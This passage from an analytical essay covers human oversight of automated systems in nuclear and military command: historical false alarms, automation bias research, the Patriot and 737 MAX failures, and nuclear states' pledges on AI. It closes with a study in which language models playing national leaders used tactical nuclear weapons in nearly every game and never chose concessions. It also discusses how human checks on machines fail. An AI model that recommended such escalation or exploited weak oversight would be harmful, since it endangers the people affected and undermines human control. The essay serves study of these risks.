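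Sagan, who wrote about the pitfalls of redundancy, was less reassured than Brown. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the same faults could have had worse consequences during a political crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. Bruce Blair thought that plans to launch while an attack was still under way had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. The two superpowers' warning systems could also affect each other. Starting bomber engines is a sensible response to weak evidence because it is reversible, but Soviet officers might have read it as preparation for a strike. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

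Brown also worried about the opposite mistake, that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. They had no answer, and found "an air of confusion" even after everyone agreed that the data were wrong.

Newer systems could remove the comparison that exposed both the 1979 and 1980 errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture so that staff can assess threats faster. If officers saw only the merged picture, a fault in the merging could look like agreement among the sensors. At the event TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman argued that a person must stay in the loop because nobody could otherwise tell whether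 the data were corrupt. In 1980, people could tell because they were able to compare the corrupt feed with a clean one.

### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

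Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted the 1983 alarm, had no power to order a launch. His job was to pass on warnings, and ground radars, senior officers and the political leadership came between his warning and any launch. They might also have dismissed the alarm, or they might not have, in a year when Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. No one therefore knows whether his doubt was all that stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles, which is the popular version given in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

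The satellites gave a false warning, and Petrov doubted it. Radar could not yet help him, because missiles take several minutes to come into a radar's view. He later gave sensible reasons for his doubt, including that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that he knew the system was new and untested. But most of the story comes from interviews he gave years afterwards, and accounts differ even on what he did. The Center says he did not report the alert to his superiors, while in other accounts he reported it as a malfunction. Petrov is probably the best-known example of a human safeguard against nuclear war, but the evidence about him is much weaker than the evidence about the American alarms.

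On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could see that it was heading away from Russia.

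In this case the advance notice failed, but the tracking worked. A second kind of sensor offers little protection against this sort of alarm, because the rocket is real and both sensors would correctly report it. The useful layers against a real but harmless rocket are advance notice and enough time to see where it goes. American officers had faced the same problem in March 1980, when the Soviet navy fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

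The 1995 record is limited. Yeltsin's remark is public, but Russia has not opened its files, and analysts disagree about whether his officers ever thought an attack was likely. Yeltsin also had political reasons to look in charge, because the war in Chechnya was going badly.

### Perimeter

In all four cases, people had the chance to stop a false warning before anyone ordered a launch. The Soviet Union also built a system, Perimeter, that partly automated retaliation, because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give an order. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could carry out a "semi-automatic" strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then fire special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

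Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Some popular accounts describe a machine that could start a war by itself, but in the Archive's account, the officers in the bunker had to take the last step. Even that arrangement made Blair uneasy, because it left launch orders to a handful of people surrounded by so much automation. Perimeter's current role is also unclear. According to the Archive, it may have been operating as late as the early 1990s, and a commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed.

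The reported conditions have a weakness as layers, because one nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could meet two of them at once by registering as a detonation and cutting off the leadership. The officers would then be the only remaining layer, and they might know only what the system showed them.

Perimeter may also have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to act on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether anything lands. Automation also appeals as a deterrent, because an enemy cannot escape retaliation by killing the leaders. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

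### What machines would remove from the chain

In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), Stefan Torges of the research group Forethought argues that armies using AI should borrow safeguards from nuclear command. Torges sorts these safeguards into three types. Integrity of command ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders, through authentication codes and protection of the systems that carry orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised person or machine can reach. Soundness of command checks the order itself, by requiring more than one party to agree to it or by allowing people further down the chain to refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

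The US chain is strong on integrity. Its two-person rule gives some containment, since one rogue officer cannot launch alone. It has very little to ensure soundness. Torges plausibly explains that commanders welcome integrity and containment safeguards because both protect their control, but resist soundness safeguards because these limit them. Soundness safeguards also usually need the commanders' consent.

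Torges worries more about conventional forces. A general's order passes through many officers and soldiers, who break it into smaller orders or carry it out. They nearly always obey, but occasionally they question an order that does not fit what they can see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. If machines that always obey replaced them, nobody would question, delay or refuse a bad order. In the extreme case, one person would command everything, and whoever hacked, bribed or replaced that person would control the whole force. He argues that this risk grows well before that point, because each person removed leaves fewer people whom an attacker would have to compromise. A third danger is that the machines might pursue aims their makers never intended.

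The false alarms support only part of this. Nobody refused an order to launch in any of them, because nobody gave one. Officers doubted the data, which is a different skill from refusing an order, and a machine with access to the direct sensor feeds might have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 faster than they did. It is hard to know how often soldiers would refuse a catastrophic order, and armed forces train them to obey. A crew that can refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one, which conflicts with the "always" demand.

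Still, an attacker or a rogue commander cannot know who will refuse, and that uncertainty deters them even if refusals are rare. Torges does not rule out machines having the same deterrent effect, and his third type of safeguard could include AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. However, if thousands of drones ran the same model, a trick that got one to accept an unlawful order would probably work on the rest, so together they would provide only one layer of protection.

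## When a human counts as a safeguard

The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had a few minutes, a second set of data and the standing to tell their commanders that the computer was wrong. Without these, a person at the same desk might not have stopped anything. Yet rules about automated systems tend to specify a person's role in relation to the machine without specifying what that person can do in it.

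### In, on and out of the loop

The most widely used definitions come from the US military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
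- An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator. The supervised kind is a subclass of this one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates three levels of weapon autonomy with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The military uses "in the loop" more loosely than a control room does, where somebody approves every action. An operator who selects a formation of tanks does not have to approve each shot at it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

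Whether an operator is in the loop or on it also depends on how an army uses the weapon. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. New orders could move the operator from one position to the other without changing the drone.

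Whatever the class, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. These definitions may soon change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

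### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 thought that having a person in the loop was too weak a test. Its *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop, and no weapon fires unless they press the button, but the light determines when they press it.

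The group's alternative is "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Article 36 (2016) breaks this down into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the goal, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that roams a larger area for longer is less predictable, so its commander has less control over it. The group concedes that "meaningful" is vague and uses the word as a placeholder for a standard that governments still have to define. Even so, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

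The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact definition in 2018. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that its purpose is to help designers avoid responsibility gaps, where no one is morally responsible for what a system does. The definition has two conditions.

The first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them, and must keep doing so if those facts change. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow fails this condition, even if it gets every test picture right, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

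The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designed, deployed or used the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition.

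On this account, a person can control a system from a distance by designing it well or restricting where it operates. A driverless car that handles cyclists badly might still be under meaningful control on a road without cyclists. The account also separates control from good conduct. A commander who fires a weapon knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians has it under meaningful control. She is plainly culpable, but her control does not make the civilians any safer. Separate conditions are therefore needed to establish whether a person makes accidents rarer.

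### Five conditions

For a person to work as a layer, five things have to be in place:

1. Time to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs.
2. Information that does not come from the machine the person is checking.
3. Competence to recognise a bad action and to do something better.
4. Authority to refuse or stop the action.
5. Willingness to use that authority.

The chance that the person stops a given bad action is the product of five probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. If each is 0.9, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the safeguard is mediocre even though each condition is fairly likely to hold. If the person has independent information only one time in ten, the product is 0.1 even when the other four conditions always hold, and more training would not raise it.

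People also stop correct actions. Suppose a machine takes a million actions and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. An operator who stops 59% of the wrong ones prevents 590 errors. If she also blocks 1 in 500 of the correct ones, she causes about 2,000 needless stops. On a power grid, most of these would be minor delays, and she would be well worth having. But if a needless stop is as harmful as a wrong action, as it may be when a missile really is coming in, she makes things worse.

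Speed and volume can each leave a person too little time to act as a safeguard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Volume is easier to overlook. An operator who must approve 400 switching steps in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, if she does nothing else.

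A person's information isn't independent if their screen draws on the same data as the machine, like the stale maintenance record that misled the grid company's agent. A written explanation from the machine doesn't help much either, because it comes from the same source as the recommendation. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a US House bill from July that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. This goes further than most oversight rules, but a non-AI source is not necessarily independent. A human analyst working from the same out-of-date photograph as the AI would satisfy the bill's wording but add little.

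An operator may have formal authority that she can't use in practice. If the grid company's operator has to ring a manager before she refuses a step, she can refuse only when the manager picks up in time. Her willingness to refuse depends largely on which mistakes she would be blamed for. An operator who rejects good advice and causes a blackout has to explain herself, whereas one who accepts bad advice can blame the system. Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted the 1983 alarm, said later that he got a reprimand. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant with the opposite problem, where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

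### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Competence is the condition that automation itself weakens. Bainbridge describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a screen, the expert may perform like the novice. She will also take over only when something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, since people remember best what they use. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated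 plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

Even an expert needs a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who has to act at once after hours of passive watching has very little information to go on. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

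Laboratory studies found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

When a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions, the checker cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. At most, the checker can judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the human judgment that the company had already found inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

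Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and cockpits, and much of the paper is reasoning rather than measurement. More recent data from medicine fit its argument about skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so heavier workloads or different patients could explain some of the fall.

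People can strengthen a system as well as weaken it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge and argues that the variability designers try to remove from human work is also what makes most of their solutions work at all. The officers in 1980 had no procedure for a display whose count of incoming missiles kept changing, so they improvised.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to overlook what it misses, even when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. In the classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half had only the instruments, which were always right. The other half also had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, and they knew it was very reliable but not perfect.

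On a few occasions, the computer failed to report an event that the instruments showed. Students without the computer responded to 97% of these events, while students with it responded to only 59%. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

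Multiplying the two miss rates can badly underestimate how often the computer and the person both miss an event. Suppose the computer misses 1 event in 100. A person working alone misses 3 in 100, so a designer who assumes independence expects both to miss 3 events in 10,000. But people who have the computer miss 41% of the events that it misses, so both miss 41 in 10,000, about 14 times as many. The computer could still be worth having if it did well on everything else, but the student using it is not a second, independent layer.

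Pilots make errors similar to those students make. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits and found that, when describing their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been present. An operator's sincere statement that she checked is therefore weak evidence that she did.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports on a military task with a much larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If that pattern holds for professionals, a short introductory course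 could produce worse overseers than no course. But the researchers measured participants' existing knowledge rather than training them, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

In one of two newer experiments with chatbots, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received sound advice, so people with training and relevant expertise still let a good part of the errors through. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

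Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an optional chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback made them overrule the chatbot more often, but many still followed it. Solving puzzles is very different from working in a control room, but participants could have checked every answer with pencil and paper, and most operators cannot check every output of the systems they oversee.

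People who follow machines are not necessarily lazy. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause and one cure, when several mechanisms can produce the same error. A doctor who knows that a warning system catches nearly everything is reasoning soundly when she takes the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, but she will also miss the problems the system misses.

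Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This supports Bainbridge's point that people face an impossible task when they must check a system that outperforms them. It also suggests that people will find it harder to improve on AI decisions as the AI gets better, unless they have information that it lacks.

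### When oversight is only a requirement

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar of algorithms and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Drawing on evidence of this kind, Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies legitimise systems that officials might otherwise have rejected. An agency can answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that human instead of on those who chose the system.

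Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, would be a natural place to try this.

One reply is that imperfect oversight still catches some errors, and that officials required to prove its value might remove the people instead. Green's evidence also comes mostly from decisions such as those about bail and welfare, where the right answer is often disputed. A control-room operator may get clearer feedback. But the objection about legitimacy seems stronger for dangerous machinery than for these decisions, because engineers who count an ineffective operator as a layer of protection may leave out an interlock that would have worked.

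Experiments on remedies have had mixed results. In a later study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the machine gave no alert. Two-person crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error, which suggests that adding another person at the same screen may not fix a weak check.

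Holding people accountable has not worked reliably either. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

Changing when people see the AI's advice shows more promise. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried designs that made people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for its advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations from the AI did. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so a deployer that chooses designs by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

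Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she also wanted operators trained in general strategies. She wanted automation to fail obviously, and the main readings to reach the operator over direct wires that bypass the computer. She warned against making the computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airport security services avoid this problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, so that screeners regularly have something to find and supervisors can measure how often they find it.

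### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. A human operator was in the loop in one case and, at best, on the loop in the other.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a radar-homing missile heading for the battery. The battery's crew fired, and both airmen died. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was not working, and the battery had no link to its headquarters that could have given it a wider picture. The crew's training had focused on generic threats and firing quickly, with little on recognising false alarms. The classification rules were also generic, although a radar-homing missile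 was an unlikely threat from Iraq.

The crew had full authority to hold fire, but they lacked independent information, had little practice in doubting the computer, and had been trained to trust it. It was also a lot to ask them to hold fire when they believed a missile would hit them within a minute. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

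On 2 April, another battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the first version of Directive 3000.09, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired by itself, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. The crew had the authority to stop an engagement but did not realise that readying the launchers would make the system fire.

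The Patriots also shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles, nine of them by the US Army's count, and a slower system might have let some through. A Defense Science Board task force pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 Patriot units. That created millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very low error rate would produce a few. The task force still recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

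Current and proposed US rules are most lenient where crews have the least time to act. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden attacks from the extra senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons, and the House bill that Axios reported exempts missile defence. These exemptions make sense because a rule that demanded long deliberation would make the weapons useless. But designers should not count a crew with only a minute and one radar as much of a safeguard. Protection has to come from measures prepared beforehand, such as tested identification signals, safe air corridors and classification rules suited to the actual enemy.

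### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's designers counted on people even more explicitly in the 737 MAX. Its flight-control software included a function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, with the pilots in effect serving as the backup. Boeing's safety analysis accepted this partly because it assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds.

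In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, and 346 people died.

The pilots had the authority to overrule the software and strong reason to do so. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but it kept reactivating. The other three conditions were met much less fully. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The bad sensor also set off a stall warning and false readings of speed and altitude, so the pilots had to diagnose a fault that was corrupting their instruments. An alert meant to warn them when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

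The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted MCAS movements without simulating the other warnings that could accompany them. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds therefore came from an easier situation than the real one, and may have been optimistic even for that. A House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

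The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit saved the same aircraft from the same fault by switching off the motor that MCAS used. Their success does not prove that competent pilots were enough. The Ethiopian crew, who knew about the first crash, also switched the motor off, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

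By the time the Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, Boeing had changed the software so that MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once for each event and could never push the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it up. Pilots also had to practise the failure in a simulator.

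## What nuclear-armed states promise about AI and what the promises leave open

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like Boeing's safety analysis, these promises rely on a person at a critical point. None specifies how much time that person will have or where their information will come from.

### The wording of the pledges

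The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the pledges. They differ mainly in which steps between a sensor and a launch they cover. Some cover only the decision to launch. Others also cover "informing" that decision, which involves the sensors, the officers who assess a warning and the staff who draw up options, or "executing" it, which involves the transmitted order, the crews and the locks on the weapons.

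The United States has worded its commitment to human control over nuclear weapons in several ways. In August 2022 it joined Britain and France in promising human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out the steps before and after the decision. Congress addressed only the steps after it. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. That requirement covers a crew member turning a key but not an analyst checking a warning.

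In May 2026 the Trump administration returned to the broad version. Its report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording had applied to "critical" actions, which let officials decide which actions those were. The 2026 wording drops "critical", but it also drops "all actions", so a single analyst somewhere in the warning process might satisfy it. The promise also leaves unclear what being in the loop means for information. A person can approve a shot before a weapon fires, but a system that merges thousands of sensor readings would be useless if someone had to approve each one.

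Britain promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for using AI in those systems. France relies on the joint text of 2022. Pakistan supports human control over decisions on nuclear use. Like the three Western powers, it endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which covers informing and executing those decisions. Its stated commitment is therefore broader than China's or India's.

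China said in a November 2025 white paper that people must take ultimate responsibility and that relevant weapons systems must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Russia told the 2026 review conference that human judgment plays a decisive role in the nuclear field, but did not tie that role to any specific step. It had earlier opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

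The Arms Control Association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could not easily promise how it will control them. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch it.

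| State | Warning and advice | The decision | Orders and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes (2022, 2026) | Yes (2024, with China) | Yes (2022, 2026, section 1638) |
| Britain | Yes (2022) | Yes (2022) | Yes (2022) |
| France | Yes (2022) | Implied (2022) | Yes (2022) |
| Pakistan | Yes (2024) | Yes | Yes (2024) |
| China | No | Yes (2024) | Partly (2025) |
| India | No | Yes (2026) | Unclear |
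| Russia | Unclear | Broadly (2026) | Unclear |
| Israel, North Korea | No pledge found | No pledge found | No pledge found |

These commitments are weak in law because the international ones are not binding and section 1638 is a statement of policy about what AI "should not" do. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who ran the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, pointed out in a 2025 Arms Control Association article that the 2022 joint text does not mention AI. He also found that a draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained the same nuclear promise, but the published version did not refer to nuclear weapons. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reported that the 2026 review conference, which might have produced a shared text, ended without consensus.

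### A human decision on a machine's picture

A leader can keep the promise about the decision and still have little control over it. Suppose a warning arrives during a crisis, and AI systems handle it as follows:

1. One system selects. It picks out 12 of the last hour's 10,000 detections and shows them to the duty officers.
2. It merges the satellite and radar readings on each object into one track with one figure, such as "94% likely to be a missile".
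3. A language model summarises the intelligence on what the adversary intends.
4. Another model ranks the possible responses and sends the top three to the president's advisers.

The president then chooses one of the three responses. The choice is entirely human, but the president never saw the 9,988 other detections, the conflicting sensor reading or the fourth response. The Biden and Xi statement would permit every step. So would the clause in section 1638, as long as people carried out the order.

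Shanahan calls the danger false confidence, and he thinks it extends well beyond the warning system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military systems feed into them. An image-recognition model might mislabel a truck as a missile launcher. A language model might then include that label in a summary, and planners might base an option on the summary. Automation bias makes each person less likely to question the previous step. By the time the option reaches the president, perhaps nobody in the room knows that AI was involved.

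Accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command systems. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into these systems, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists took it as given that AI was already in parts of nuclear command systems.

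Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisited their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work on protecting nuclear communications from hackers continued. The Pentagon had also used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. If they are right, a machine with launch authority is a fairly remote prospect, but AI-written analysis could reach a president in the next crisis. They considered China's statement with the United States a valuable first step, with much work still to do.

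Speed widens the gap. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. Faster analysis could help if it gave leaders more time to think. But a participant at the Federation's meeting argued that delay is useful because it lets diplomats talk and leaders hold back. In 1995, Russian officers had to track the Norwegian rocket for several minutes before they could see that it was heading away from them. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their existing blind spots.

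### How merging can undo two independent sensors

Officers trust an alarm from both a heat-sensing satellite and a radar because something that causes a false alarm on the satellite will rarely cause one on the radar as well. Software that merges the two sensors' data can mean their readings are no longer independent, even though the screen still shows two sensors in agreement.

One way is through cueing, in which engineers may let a satellite detection lower the threshold at which the software accepts a faint radar echo as a missile. This helps catch real missiles, but it makes the radar's detection depend partly on the satellite's alarm. If the radar then falsely detects a missile after one in ten of the satellite's false alarms, a double alarm means an attack only about 9% of the time, as in the earlier calculation with a common cause.

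A single model that interprets both feeds can also misread both for the same reason. No country has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train such a model largely on missile tests and simulations. A wrong assumption in the simulations, for example about how decoys behave, could distort both readings.

Merging early-warning data also has advantages. Software that accounts for how the sensors' errors are related may weigh the readings better than a tired officer would. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) thinks AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. The specialists at the Federation's meeting said that merging the data might raise the risk of an accidental error, but that AI could also improve the analysis of surveillance data.

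An armed force can give its officers both the merged picture and the separate ones. It can have each sensor produce its own result before receiving anything from the other, and send both results to a display that bypasses the model. The officers can then use the merged picture and still catch a fault in it, but none of the pledges requires this arrangement.

### Language models as leaders in nuclear crises

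Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known test of what models would tend to recommend if they advised on nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War United States and Soviet Union. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

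Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents, which gave a nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

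At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated a severe but less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

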